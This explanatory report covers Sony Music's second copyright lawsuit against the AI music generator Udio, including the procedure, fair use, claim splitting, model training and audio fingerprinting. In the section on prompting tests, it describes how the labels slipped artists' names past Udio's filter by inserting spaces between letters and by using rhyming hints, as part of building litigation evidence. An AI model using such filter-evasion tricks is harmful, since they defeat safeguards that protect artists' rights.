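# Sony Music's second lawsuit against the AI music generator Udio

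## What does Sony accuse Udio of?

On July 20, 2026, Sony Music Entertainment, one of the world's three major record companies, sued Udio, an AI service that generates songs from written descriptions. Nine Sony subsidiaries joined the suit, which was filed in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York. Sony Music Entertainment's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Udio copied 30,117 of the companies' sound recordings without permission and used the copies to train its models.

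Sony sued Uncharted Labs, Inc., which makes Udio and does business under that name. It also sued ten "John Does", placeholders for people Sony cannot yet identify who may have helped gather the recordings.

The artists on the list include Alicia Keys, Dolly Parton, Elvis Presley, Beyoncé, Bob Dylan, Britney Spears and Michael Jackson, according to Engadget's *Sony files another lawsuit against AI music generator Udio*, which relies on a copy that The Verge obtained. The list covers only part of what Sony thinks Udio took. Sony, which controls rights in well over a million recordings, alleges that hundreds of thousands of files in Udio's training data (the audio from which the models learned) match recordings that it or its affiliates own or control.

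Sony first sued Udio in June 2024, together with Universal and Warner, the other two major labels, which have since settled and licensed their music to Udio. That case now covers 333 recordings. Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music sues Udio again, asserting over 30,000 recordings* reports that Sony filed the second suit after a judge refused to let it add the extra recordings to the first.

Sony makes three claims. The first is that Udio infringed copyright by copying recordings made on or after February 15, 1972. The second is that Udio also copied older recordings, which are covered by a different statute. In the third, Sony alleges that Udio got the music by bypassing the technical protections YouTube uses to prevent downloading, which US law forbids separately from any copying that follows. Sony wants damages of up to $150,000 per recording and a court order to stop the infringement.

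These are all allegations so far. A US lawsuit opens with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out in numbered paragraphs what it believes happened. The defendant must then file an answer that responds to each paragraph by admitting it, denying it, or saying it doesn't know enough to do either, which counts as a denial. Admissions are useful to outsiders because the plaintiff no longer has to prove an admitted fact. After the answer comes discovery, in which each side must let the other inspect relevant evidence.

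As part of discovery in the first lawsuit, Udio has had to let some of the Sony companies inspect its code and training audio since March 20, 2025. Sony wrote the list in its second complaint after inspecting this material. When it first sued in 2024, it didn't have this access and had to guess.

### The service

Former researchers from Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory, launched Udio on April 10, 2024. Co-founder David Ding was its first chief executive, and co-founder Andrew Sanchez runs it now. Ding said the aim was to make music that listeners could not tell apart from the work of professional human producers.

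Udio users type a description of the song they want, which can include a genre, theme, story or lyrics. Udio's *Answer of Defendant Uncharted Labs, Inc. to Complaint* (2024) gives the example of a prompt for early-1980s synth-pop with an upbeat tempo and a somber feel. Within seconds, the service returns two audio files, which the user can edit with a "remix" feature. Paying subscribers can also upload a recording as a prompt. Sanchez told an interviewer in May 2026 that more than 90% of users ask for a song in the style of a favorite artist or song.

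Udio was free at first, with a limit of 600 files a month. On May 8, 2024, it introduced subscriptions that ran from $10 a month for 1,200 30-second clips to $30 a month for 4,800. Each clip cost less than a cent, and the cheaper plan covered ten hours of audio a month. Sony alleges that Udio has since adjusted its prices but still charges customers more to generate more.

Hardly any of this is in dispute. Udio admitted the launch date, the features and the 2024 prices when it answered the same allegations in the first lawsuit.

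### How a music generator learns

A music generator like Udio's is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers by running the network on many examples and correcting it each time, without anyone at Udio writing rules for what a chorus or a drum fill should sound like.

Sony Music Entertainment alleges that Udio built its models in several steps. Udio first collected huge numbers of recordings, along with descriptive data about them, from YouTube and similar sources. It then removed unwanted material and put the rest into standard formats. Next, it made further copies and encoded them in a form that a model can process. It trained the models on the encoded recordings, then refined the models, probably using the recordings again, and kept the copies afterwards.

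Sony lists the steps in such detail because copyright gives an owner control over reproduction. Each step that makes a new copy could therefore be a separate infringement, whatever the finished model does.

Udio has admitted in outline how it trained its models. In its *Answer of Defendant Uncharted Labs, Inc. to First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in the first lawsuit, the company admits that it built them by showing a neural network a "vast amount" of different recordings, from which the models derived "statistical insights" about how music sounds. It admits that it then made further technical refinements, and that it obtained training audio from YouTube, some of it with the downloading tool YT-DLP.

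Udio hasn't conceded that the 30,117 recordings on Sony's list were in its training data. It filed its answer to the second lawsuit on August 27, 2026. Music Business Worldwide's *Udio continues to argue that its AI training was ‘quintessential fair use’* quotes the key passage, in which Udio pleads that it lacks the knowledge to judge Sony's matching results and denies them on that basis. The denial is rather thin, since Udio holds the data. Two years earlier, Udio had told the court that its training recordings "presumably included" some that the plaintiffs owned, and that the case was "not a 'whodunnit.'"

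The number of audio files is also secret. In a sworn statement, Sanchez (2026) asked the court to keep it from the public because a competitor could use it to work out how much music it takes to build a product like Udio's.

Udio hasn't published its design either, but a system with a published design can help show what "encoding" and "statistical insights" mean. *Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (2023), by Jade Copet and colleagues at Meta, describes one called MusicGen.

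Digital audio is a list of numbers that measure a sound wave. MusicGen uses 32,000 measurements per second, far too many for a model to predict one by one over a whole song, so a separate neural network, EnCodec, compresses the sound first. It divides each second into 50 slices and describes each slice with four codes, each of which points to one of 2,048 entries in a learned table. The first code gives a rough approximation of the slice, and each of the other three corrects some of the remaining error. This reduces a second of music from 32,000 numbers to 200, which a decoder can turn back into sound that closely resembles the original.

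Training is then a guessing game. The model receives the codes of a real recording up to some moment, plus a text description of the track, and assigns a probability to each of the 2,048 possible values of an upcoming code. The training program looks up the code that actually came next and computes a penalty:

penalty = −log₂ p(actual code | earlier codes, description)

A model that has learned nothing gives every value the same probability, 1/2,048, and the penalty is 11 bits. If it gives the right value a probability of one half, the penalty is 1 bit. After each round of guesses, the program adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. With enough music (Meta's researchers used 20,000 hours, all of it licensed), the parameters come to reflect which sounds tend to follow others, and which sounds go with words like "jazz" or "somber".

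To generate a song, the software runs the same model without a recording to check against. It takes the user's description, gets the probabilities for the next codes, picks values at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds them to the sequence and repeats. Thirty seconds of music takes 6,000 codes, which the decoder then converts to audio. Because the picks are random, one description can produce many different pieces.

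Udio's models may work differently in the details. Some music generators start with random noise and remove it in stages until music is left, rather than predicting codes in order. But all these methods compare the model's output with real recordings during training, so the developer needs copies of the recordings.

Sony Music Entertainment alleges that Udio's models have "indelibly memorized" the recordings used to train them, and points to outputs that resemble well-known tracks. It attributes the resemblance to overfitting, which happens when a model fits its training examples so closely that it reproduces parts of them. Udio told the court in 2024 that its model "does not store copies of any sound recordings" and instead stores information about musical styles.

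A rough calculation using MusicGen suggests that both sides are overstating their case. Its largest version has 3.3 billion parameters, which take up about 6.6 gigabytes at two bytes each. Its 20,000 hours of training music would fill about 4,600 gigabytes as uncompressed audio and about 20 gigabytes as compressed codes. The model is therefore too small to contain its whole training set, but it has room for some recordings, most likely those repeated many times in the data. It is unclear how much of their training data Udio's models could contain, because the size of that data is sealed. Sony's claim doesn't depend on the answer, since it alleges that the infringement was complete once Udio had made the copies.

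The last step on Sony's list is keeping the copies. Sony alleges that Udio maintains a permanent library of recordings and uses it to train new models, test old ones and develop products. It pleads the existence of this library "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they think is true but can't yet vouch for directly. Udio still had the data in 2025, when Sony's side inspected it. But a company being sued has to preserve relevant evidence, and Udio told the court in August 2024 that it had done so. The files' continued existence therefore proves little, and Sony needs to show that Udio kept using them.

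### Songs, recordings and the year 1972

A piece of recorded music usually has two copyrights, one in the song (its notes, chords and lyrics) and one in the sound recording, which is a particular performance captured on tape or disk. If two bands record the same song, there are three copyrights, one in the song and one in each recording. Music publishers generally own or manage the copyrights in songs, and record labels own or manage those in recordings. For example, "My Way" came up in the first lawsuit. Universal claims the copyright in Frank Sinatra's recording, but the song apparently belongs to two publishers outside the case, and Spotify carries hundreds of other recordings of it.

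Sony is suing as an owner of recordings, and the copyright in a recording is unusually narrow. The Copyright Act lets anyone make a new recording that imitates an old one, however closely, provided that the new one consists entirely of independently made sounds. By contrast, a photograph can infringe the copyright in an earlier photograph just by looking too much like it. The rule for recordings allowed Taylor Swift to re-record her early albums when someone else owned the originals.

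According to Udio, the exception for imitations was a compromise that addressed the record industry's own worries. Labels lobbied in the 1950s and 1960s for protection against people who copied and sold records, but many in the business also feared lawsuits over records that merely shared a style.

If Udio produces a track that sounds just like a Sony recording but contains none of its sounds, Sony has no claim over that track as owner of the recording. In the first lawsuit, the labels stated that they were not alleging that Udio's outputs infringed. Sony's infringement claims in the second lawsuit likewise rest on the copies that Udio made and kept for training, and Sony cites the outputs' resemblance to its recordings as evidence of that copying.

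Udio calls its outputs lawful "per se", which may be right only for the copyright in recordings. A generated track that reproduced the melody or lyrics of "My Way" could still infringe the copyright in the song, and the publishers would be the ones to sue.

Federal copyright didn't cover sound recordings until Congress added them in a 1971 law. That law applied only to recordings made on or after February 15, 1972, and left older ones to differing state laws. In 2018, Congress brought the older recordings into a federal scheme with the Music Modernization Act. Much of the best-known work of Elvis Presley and Bob Dylan predates the 1972 cutoff, so a label with Sony's catalog has to plead two infringement claims where a younger company might need one.

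The owner of a newer recording registers the copyright with the US Copyright Office. The owner of an older one files a schedule of recordings instead, and can claim statutory damages and lawyers' fees only after the Office has added the recording to a public index. Sony Music Entertainment alleges that it has done what the law requires for every recording on its list. In the first lawsuit, Udio argues in general terms that some of the registrations are invalid and that Sony may not own all the rights it asserts.

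Udio's main defense, fair use, is the same for old and new recordings because the 2018 act extended the rule to the older ones. Under US copyright law, fair use makes some copying lawful without the owner's permission. A court weighs four factors to decide whether it applies: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the work's market or value.

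## Why did Sony file a second lawsuit instead of enlarging the first?

Sony tried to enlarge the first lawsuit, but the judge refused. Udio wanted a ruling on fair use as soon as possible, while Sony wanted to add about 30,000 recordings to the case before that ruling.

Sony can claim damages for each recording, so a list of 30,000 gives Udio a much stronger reason to settle than a list of 333, as Complete Music Update pointed out in *Sony Music sues Udio for a second time* (2026).

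### How the first lawsuit shrank

The three major labels filed the first lawsuit on June 24, 2024, and also sued Suno, a rival music generator, in Boston. Their trade group, the Recording Industry Association of America, announced both suits that day, according to ABC News' *Music record labels sue AI song-generators Suno and Udio for copyright infringement*. The claims in the two cases are nearly identical, and the cases have proceeded in parallel since.

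Under the schedule in the Udio case, the labels could change their complaint without the judge's permission until March 25, 2025. Some of them gained access to Udio's training data on March 20, so they had five days to act on whatever they found. After that, they needed permission, known as leave to amend. Under federal rules, judges should give leave freely "when justice so requires", but a judge can refuse if the plaintiff waited too long or the change would be unfair to the defendant.

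The labels amended their complaint once, to add the YouTube claim. Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music moves to add more than 30,000 copyrighted recordings* dates this to September 2025, while Udio gives the filing date as October 6. The labels didn't add a longer list of recordings then, but said they meant to "at an appropriate time."

Universal settled that October and Warner in November. On April 15, 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein let the YouTube claim go ahead (Bloomberg Law, *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid*, 2026). When Udio answered the amended complaint two weeks later, the only remaining plaintiffs were three Sony companies.

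### The fight over the longer list

Sony asked for leave to add the recordings on May 22, 2026. In *Plaintiffs' Motion for Leave to Amend Complaint* (2026), it argued that it could identify the works only after seeing the training data, and that it had done so diligently. It said the change would not harm Udio beyond extending the deadline for producing documents, then June 26. As a fallback, it proposed that the judge allow the recordings but postpone all discovery about who owned them until both sides had filed their fair use motions.

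Udio replied that the new complaint "would effectively start discovery over from scratch" for tens of thousands of works and several new parties, according to Music In Africa's *Sony moves to expand Udio lawsuit with 30 000 recording claim*. The new parties were seven more Sony labels. For each recording, Sony has to show that one of its companies owns the copyright and has met the registration rules. Udio has the right to test this, which can mean going through old contracts with artists and other labels. Udio said all this would delay a decision on fair use by months.

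Udio also asked why Sony had needed the training data at all, since the labels had named recordings in 2024 without any discovery. This argument is weak. In 2024 the labels had worked backwards from Udio's outputs, writing prompts that closely described a particular recording and checking whether the result resembled it. They called compiling these first lists "a highly manual and burdensome process", and it is hard to imagine anyone doing it for 30,000 recordings.

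Udio's objection to the delay is stronger. Fourteen months passed between the first access to the data and the motion, and the labels amended their complaint partway through that period without adding the works. Sony explained that it had to develop a process for finding its own recordings among an enormous number of audio files. It also pointed out in its *Proposed Second Amended Complaint* (2026) that Udio had known since the original complaint that a longer list was coming. But that notice wouldn't help much in planning discovery if nobody knew how long the list would be.

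Hellerstein refused the request on June 29. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings*, he wrote that adding the works near the end of document discovery would require much more production and review, lead to further disputes and "materially alter the scope of the case before me". He also found that the change would prejudice Udio by delaying "the legal questions at the heart of this matter" (Todd, 2026, *Litigator of the Week Runners-Up and Shout-Outs*). So he largely accepted Udio's argument about delay. Sony's fallback might have reduced the delay, but it would still have added seven new plaintiffs and some 30,000 works to a case that was close to finishing document discovery.

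The judge wrote that Sony could still seek to stop infringement of all its works, including the other recordings, and recover damages for them, but that "there is no requirement that it be done in this lawsuit."

Sony acted on the judge's remark and filed the second lawsuit three weeks later. The ten plaintiffs are the three companies from the first lawsuit and the seven labels that Sony had wanted to add to it. Sony cites the remark twice in the new complaint, once to explain why it is suing again and once to reserve the right to add more recordings later.

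Udio answered on August 27, two days after the rescheduled August 25 deadline for producing documents in the first lawsuit. Music Business Worldwide expected both sides to ask next for summary judgment on fair use, a ruling by the judge without a trial on the ground that the important facts aren't in dispute. News reports up to early December 2026 mention no such ruling, no settlement with Sony and no order pausing the second lawsuit or joining it to the first.

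### Why the numbers differ

Sony's filings contain four different counts of recordings.

| Count | Where it appears | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 333 | First lawsuit | The recordings still at issue there |
| 30,442 | Sony's motion of May 22, 2026 | The recordings in the proposed new complaint |
| "Approximately" 30,304 | The text of that proposed complaint | The recordings Sony had "elected to prosecute" |
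| 30,117 | Second lawsuit, July 20, 2026 | The recordings on the list attached to the complaint |

Some news reports describe 30,442 as the number of recordings Sony wanted to add, and others as the total it wanted to reach. The total is more likely, because the second lawsuit has 325 fewer recordings than the motion, very close to the 333 already in the first case. Sony probably removed those 333 from the list, since it was already suing over them, and made a few other corrections.

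The figure of 30,304 is harder to explain, because Sony filed it on the same day as the higher one. It is oddly exact for a number described as "approximate", and may be an earlier count that nobody updated. The differences are too small to affect the dispute.

### Can Sony sue twice over the same training?

US courts expect a plaintiff to bring all claims arising from one set of events in one lawsuit. Someone hurt in a car crash can't sue the other driver for a broken leg and then sue again for a broken arm. Lawyers call suing twice in this way claim splitting. Once the first case has ended in a final judgment, a rule called claim preclusion bars the second suit. While the first case is still going, the judge in the second can dismiss the second suit, pause it or combine it with the first.

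The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, whose decisions bind the federal courts in New York, ruled on a similar sequence of events in *Curtis v. Citibank* (2000). Employees suing the bank for race discrimination asked to add claims to their case. The judge refused because they had asked too late, so they filed a second suit in the same court. The appeals court held that plaintiffs can't use a second suit to get around the rules on amending a complaint. It upheld the dismissal of claims they could have brought in the first case and revived only those based on later events.

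In *Northern Assurance v. Square D* (2000), the same court explained that the second suit is barred by the plaintiff's duty to bring all related claims against a defendant at once, not by the refusal of an amendment. The insurer in that case could go ahead because it was suing a company that had not been a defendant in the first suit.

Sony can't avoid the problem that way, because Udio is the defendant in both cases. Courts usually ask whether the two sets of claims arise from the same transaction or a connected series of transactions, and Sony has come close to conceding that they do. In May, it argued that adding the recordings would be efficient because the claims rested on "the same underlying facts" as those already in the case. That argument supported amending the first suit, but it makes a separate one harder to defend. The seven new plaintiffs probably don't help Sony much either,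 since courts often treat a parent company and the subsidiaries it controls as the same party for this purpose.

Sony's best reply is to cite the judge's remark. The *Restatement (Second) of Judgments*, a summary of US law that courts often follow, makes an exception where the first court has expressly reserved the plaintiff's right to bring a second action. Sony can argue that Hellerstein did this when he wrote that it needn't pursue all its works in the first lawsuit. Udio can argue that he was describing Sony's rights in general terms and wasn't ruling on claim splitting. Sony probably has the stronger argument, because it would be strange for a judge to turn a plaintiff away and say it could sue over the works elsewhere if that weren't true.

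Sony can also argue that the claims in the two lawsuits are separate. Each recording has its own copyright, ownership history and award of statutory damages, so copying one song arguably isn't the same wrong as copying another. But the evidence of how Udio collected and used the recordings would be largely the same in both cases.

Sony could also reply that Udio hid the facts. The Second Circuit allows an exception where the defendant fraudulently concealed evidence, or where the plaintiff couldn't have found it with reasonable effort. Udio did refuse at first to identify its training data. But when the labels amended their complaint in October 2025, some of the Sony companies had already had access to the data for more than six months, so this argument has the same problem of delay as the motion.

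*Curtis* also allows claims based on later events. If Udio made new copies to train newer models after the labels filed the first lawsuit, Sony should be able to sue over those copies, but it would have to show when Udio made them.

Udio doesn't seem to have raised the issue. Music Business Worldwide's report on Udio's August answer lists defenses including fair use, innocent infringement, misuse of market power and a lack of provable injury, but not claim splitting. A defendant normally has to plead a defense like this early or risk losing it, but judges often let defendants amend their answers and can act against duplicate suits without being asked. Raising the issue would also be awkward for Udio, because it persuaded the court to keep these recordings out of the first lawsuit and would now have to argue that Sony could only have sued over them there.

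The rule is therefore a risk for Sony, but dismissal looks unlikely while both cases are pending. If the judge in the second lawsuit objects to the overlap, a pause would be the more natural remedy. Fully combining the cases would bring back the works that Hellerstein had just kept out.

### The three-year limit

Sony had a good reason to sue again before a fair use ruling in the first lawsuit, even if that ruling will settle most of the argument. Under the Copyright Act, an owner must sue within three years after a claim "accrued", and a lawsuit over 333 recordings doesn't pause that deadline for the others.

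Udio must have copied the recordings behind its first models before its launch on April 10, 2024. If the three-year limit runs from the date of copying, Sony's claims over those copies would all expire by April 10, 2027. By filing on July 20, 2026, Sony covered everything Udio copied from July 20, 2023 onward. Its claims would be late only for recordings Udio copied before that date, which was almost nine months before the launch.

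The Second Circuit gives owners more time than this. In *Psihoyos v. John Wiley & Sons* (2014), it held that the three years begin when the owner discovers the infringement, or should have discovered it with reasonable care. Under that rule, Sony's time started in 2024 at the earliest, after Udio launched and the labels began to suspect it of infringement. Sony might argue that it started in March 2025, when Sony first had access to the data. But the Supreme Court has never decided whether the three years should run from discovery. In *Warner Chappell Music v. Nealy* (2024), it assumed that they do, and held that an owner with a timely claim can recover damages however long ago the infringement took place. Relying on the discovery rule would therefore have been risky for Sony, and filing in July 2026 made it mostly unnecessary.

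Because of the time limit, a dismissal could also hurt Sony more than a pause. Sony keeps its filing date if a judge pauses the second lawsuit, but after a dismissal, even one with permission to file again, it might have to start over with some of the time already gone. If Hellerstein had allowed the amendment, Sony could have argued that the new claims counted as filed in June 2024, because federal rules sometimes let an amendment take the date of the original complaint.

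### What a ruling in the first lawsuit would do to the second

The main legal question is the same in both cases. If a court decides an issue between two parties, and its final judgment depends on that decision, neither party can argue the issue again in a later case. This rule, called issue preclusion, is narrower than claim preclusion because it settles one question rather than the whole dispute.

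If Udio wins on fair use in the first case, it would argue that the decision also covers the 30,117 recordings, since it used the same process to train the same models on them. Sony could try to show that the new recordings are different, perhaps because they have a market that the first 333 lacked. That would be hard to show for the whole list, which presumably includes many recordings much like the first 333. The court would have to decide the YouTube claim separately.

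If Sony wins the first lawsuit, Udio probably could not raise fair use again over the same training. The second lawsuit would then be about whether Sony owns each recording, whether Udio copied it and how much Udio should pay. Resolving those questions for 30,117 recordings would still take a lot of work, but most defendants who had lost their main defense would rather settle than go through it.

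A win would also carry a risk for Sony, because claim preclusion allows a plaintiff only one judgment on each claim, whether it wins or loses. If a court treated both lawsuits as a single claim, a final judgment for Sony on 333 recordings could end its case on the other 30,117. Sony would then depend heavily on the judge's remark and on Udio's failure to object while both cases were pending.

None of this would happen immediately. A summary judgment ruling on fair use might leave other claims undecided, which would delay a final judgment. The loser would almost certainly appeal, and a Second Circuit decision on the legal questions would bind the trial judges in both cases.

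### Two other second lawsuits

Music publishers had already used the same strategy against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models. After Judge Eumi Lee refused to let them expand their first lawsuit, which concerns song lyrics, they filed a second in January 2026, and it also went to Lee. *After Judge Hellerstein denies leave to amend to add 30,000 songs* (2026), a post on the legal blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, compares Sony's strategy with theirs and predicts that both Udio cases will also end up before one judge.

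The music publishers' two cases against Anthropic show a similar difference in size. In the first, the publishers have asked for summary judgment over 499 songs, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). The second covers more than 20,000 songs, and the publishers are asking for $3 billion. It also differs from the first by including the alleged mass copying of sheet music and songbooks, as described in Law360's *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive*.

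On November 4, 2026, the judge dismissed the publishers' claims over the 20,000 songs but allowed them to revise their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. This is probably not a bad sign for Sony on claim splitting, because a plaintiff usually can't fix that problem by rewriting the complaint. A judge who thought the publishers had no right to a second suit would have had little reason to let them revise it. The first case is further along. Lee held a hearing on fair use on October 30, where she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

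The closest parallel is the Suno litigation, in which Sony and Universal are still plaintiffs. In May 2026 they asked to expand their list of recordings from 560 to 61,026. After Hellerstein turned Sony down in New York, Suno urged the judge in its case, F. Dennis Saylor, in a letter to do the same. Suno argued that expansion would be even more disruptive in its case, where lawyers had already begun questioning witnesses and the court had set a deadline for the final motions, according to Complete Music Update's *Judge should block major label attempts to expand track lists* (2026).

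Saylor refused the expansion on August 18. He went further than Hellerstein by suggesting that the labels file a separate, related suit, which he said the court could pause until it had ruled on fair use. The labels filed that suit against Suno on September 18 over 60,202 recordings, and the court assigned it to Saylor too, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). Because Saylor proposed the separate suit, the labels can answer any complaint about claim splitting more strongly than Sony can in New York.

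Suno hasn't made that complaint, at least in the defenses listed in PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). Those defenses do include the time limit, fair use and invalid registrations. On October 30, Suno asked Saylor to pause the second suit until he decides summary judgment in the first. It argued that the two cases share the same claims, facts and defenses, an argument a defendant would also make to get the second suit dismissed.

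On the day Suno asked for the pause, Saylor amended the schedule in the first Suno case, making initial expert reports due on January 28, 2027, and motions for a final decision due on June 22, 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). If he grants the pause, the court will probably not take up the 60,202 recordings until at least the second half of 2027. The labels would then have something close to what Sony offered Hellerstein in May, with the long list on file and the argument over who owns the recordings postponed until after the fair use question is decided.

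## How did Sony find its recordings in Udio's training data?

Sony used audio fingerprinting, which reduces a recording to a compact numerical summary and searches a database for a match. It could do this only after it gained access to Udio's training data in March 2025. The labels' earlier evidence came from songs that Udio generated.

### The prompting tests

Fifteen days after Udio's launch, the labels asked the company for a complete list of its training material, and Udio refused. They then tested the service by picking a famous recording, describing its decade, genre, subject and singer in a prompt, and supplying lyrics from the song. Using the original lyrics made it easier to hear whether Udio's melody also followed the original.

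One test used Mariah Carey's "All I Want for Christmas Is You", a Sony recording. The labels prompted Udio for holiday music with a "remarkable vocal range" and spelled Carey's name with a space after every letter, presumably to get past a filter. Sony Music alleges that the track Udio produced had nearly the same melody as the original on every line except one. The labels transcribed both versions into sheet music in the same key and colored the matching notes. They said they had generated 12 tracks containing portions of the song.

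In another test, the labels entered lyrics from Frank Sinatra's "My Way" with the prompt "jazz frank Jacques sinatra Revaux my way ballad 1969" (Jacques Revaux co-wrote the music). They heard a voice like Sinatra's and similar melodies throughout.

Udio replied that this did not prove Sinatra's recording was in the training data, because a model could have learned the melody from any of the hundreds of other versions. Udio added that the labels' lawyers had broken its terms of service by entering someone else's lyrics.

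Udio was right about the melody, but its reply doesn't explain the voice, because a model wouldn't learn what Sinatra sounded like from another singer's cover. The labels also got vocals resembling Bruce Springsteen's by asking for an artist whose name "rhymes with Truce Stringbean", but a model could learn his voice from any of dozens of albums. The tests could suggest that a song or a singer was in the training data, but they were poor at identifying a specific recording, and Sony has to name the recordings it is suing over.

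The labels also called the similarities "impossible" unless Udio had trained on their recordings. That claim is too strong, because they didn't say how many attempts each success took or compare the results with songs they knew weren't in the data. Users noticed similarities too. On April 17, 2024, one posted a video of Udio imitating the Swedish rapper Bladee after the user pasted in a music database's descriptive tags for one of his albums. The post drew a million views, and others did the same with different artists. Within three hours, Udio had removed several of the tracks. It also temporarily switched off "Manual Mode", which sends a user's prompt to the model without rewriting it.

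In the second lawsuit, Sony Music Entertainment mentions the tests only briefly and relies mainly on what it found in the data itself.

### Inspecting the data

Sony's side inspected the data in secured rooms at the office of Udio's lawyers. Under the rules Udio (2026) described in a court brief, the computers had no internet connection, only lawyers and others with special permission could see the material, and with few exceptions no copies could leave the room.

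Under these rules, Sony couldn't take the audio away or look up songs online from the computers that held it. Listening wasn't practical either, since playing 200,000 four-minute songs nonstop would take a year and a half. Fingerprinting solved both problems, because a computer can make the fingerprints inside the room and send them out without the music.

### How fingerprinting works

Sony used a service from Audible Magic, whose method is proprietary, but a well-known published method shows the general idea. Jaap Haitsma and Ton Kalker, then at the electronics company Philips, described it in *A Highly Robust Audio Fingerprinting System* (2002).

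Two files of the same recording can contain quite different numbers if one is louder or more heavily compressed. The Philips system therefore starts by making a spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has at different pitches from moment to moment. It cuts the audio into overlapping slices, each starting 11.6 milliseconds after the last, and measures the energy in each slice across 33 pitch bands.

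Next, it turns the table into a code of ones and zeros. For each pair of neighboring bands, it subtracts the energy in the higher band from the energy in the lower one, and checks whether this gap has grown since the previous slice. If E(n, m) is the energy of slice n in band m, the rule is:

bit = 1 if [E(n, m) − E(n, m+1)] − [E(n−1, m) − E(n−1, m+1)] > 0, otherwise 0

Here is a small made-up example with four bands:

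| | Band 1 | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First slice | 9 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Second slice | 8 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

The gaps are 4, −1 and 4 in the first slice and 2, 2 and 1 in the second. Only the middle gap has grown, so the code is 010. Turning down the volume would scale all the energies by the same factor, which changes the size of the gaps but not which ones grow, so the code would still be 010.

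With 33 bands, each slice gives a 32-bit code. Three seconds of music gives 256 codes, or 8,192 bits. To compare two three-second passages, the system counts the bits that differ. Unrelated passages should differ in about half their bits, and Haitsma and Kalker counted two passages as the same if no more than 35% differed. When they converted four songs to MP3 files of ordinary quality, about 8% of the bits changed, so the songs still matched easily.

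Two unrelated passages are extremely unlikely to match by chance, even though a match allows up to 35% of the bits to differ. If every bit were a coin toss, the passages would differ in 4,096 bits on average, with a standard deviation of about 45. Neighboring slices overlap, so their bits aren't independent, and Haitsma and Kalker tripled the standard deviation to about 136 to allow for this. A match requires at most 2,867 differences, which is nine standard deviations below the average, so the probability of a chance match is less than one in 10¹⁹.

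A large database has too many passages to compare one by one, so the system keeps an index of where each 32-bit code occurs. If 8% of the bits are wrong, about 7% of the codes, or around 18 of the 256, should have no errors. Each of these points to places in the database where the system can run the full comparison.

The method has weaknesses. It became unreliable when Haitsma and Kalker changed a song's speed by more than about 2.5%, so it would miss some altered copies. It can also match different recordings that share audio, such as an original and its remaster, or a hip-hop track and the older record it samples. But it generally won't match a cover, because a new performance has different sounds. It therefore suits Sony's purpose much better than the prompting tests, where a cover of "My Way" could explain the result.

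These figures don't measure Audible Magic's accuracy, and Sony gives no error rate for it in its complaints. Sony cites a 2010 ruling in a case against the file-sharing service LimeWire, in which the court called this kind of technology "the most effective available means of content-recognition filtering". That is good evidence that the technology works, but even an effective filter can make occasional mistakes, which would matter in a lawsuit's list of works.

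### From hundreds of thousands of matches to 30,117

Record labels routinely send their recordings to Audible Magic, which fingerprints them for its database. Sony's side fingerprinted the files in Udio's training data and sent those fingerprints to Audible Magic for comparison. Sony reports that this produced hundreds of thousands of matches.

Universal Music Group and Sony Music's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Leave to Amend* (2026), from their case against Suno, describes this process more fully. The labels' experts spent two weeks in the secured room making fingerprints. They then sent the fingerprints to Audible Magic, whose work lasted from late November 2025 to January 2, 2026. The labels had proposed this plan in May 2025, but Suno objected to sending the fingerprints out on security grounds. The two sides reached an agreement only in October, after a judge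 had expressed skepticism about Suno's objection.

Each result gave the artist, the title, the company that had supplied the recording to Audible Magic, and an ISRC, a standard code that identifies a particular recording. Sony still had to connect the matches to its copyrights. For recordings made since 1972, its staff picked out matches they thought Sony had registered and gathered the registration certificates for those artists. They then looked up the ISRC of each registered recording in Sony's own database and compared it by hand with the code in the match results. Finally, they removed works for which Sony's US rights had clearly ended.

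Sony probably did much the same with the Udio results. It used Audible Magic in both cases, and Daniel Delorey gave sworn statements about the analysis in both.

Sony says it limited the list to keep the litigation orderly. "Hundreds of thousands" must mean at least 200,000, so the 30,117 recordings are at most about 15% of the total. The list is unlikely to be a random sample. If Sony worked as it did in the Suno case, it favored recordings whose paperwork was easy to find, which would tend to leave out obscure ones.

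Sony is inconsistent about what it counted. In one part of the second complaint, it alleges that it found hundreds of thousands of its *works*, and in another that hundreds of thousands of audio *files* matched its recordings. YouTube often has many uploads of the same hit, and if Udio downloaded several of them, each would be a separate file. The number of different Sony recordings in the data could therefore be well below the number of matching files. This doesn't affect the list, provided Sony removed duplicates.

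### What a match proves

A reliable match shows that a file in Udio's collection contains the same recorded performance as a file Sony gave Audible Magic. That is strong evidence that Udio copied the recording, since it could hardly have the file without copying it.

It is weaker evidence that Udio trained a model on the file, because Sony alleges that only "a portion" of what Udio collected went into training. To show that a particular recording reached a model, Sony would need more evidence, such as records of the training runs or the code that selected the files. Sony has had access to the code, but it doesn't describe tracing any recording this way in the second complaint.

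This gap may not help Udio much, since Sony treats the download itself as an infringement. If Udio kept a file without training on it, it would also have trouble using training to justify the copy.

A match also doesn't show where Udio got a file. Udio has admitted taking audio from YouTube, but that doesn't establish how it got any particular recording on the list. Sony therefore needs evidence beyond Audible Magic's results to support its claim about YouTube's protections.

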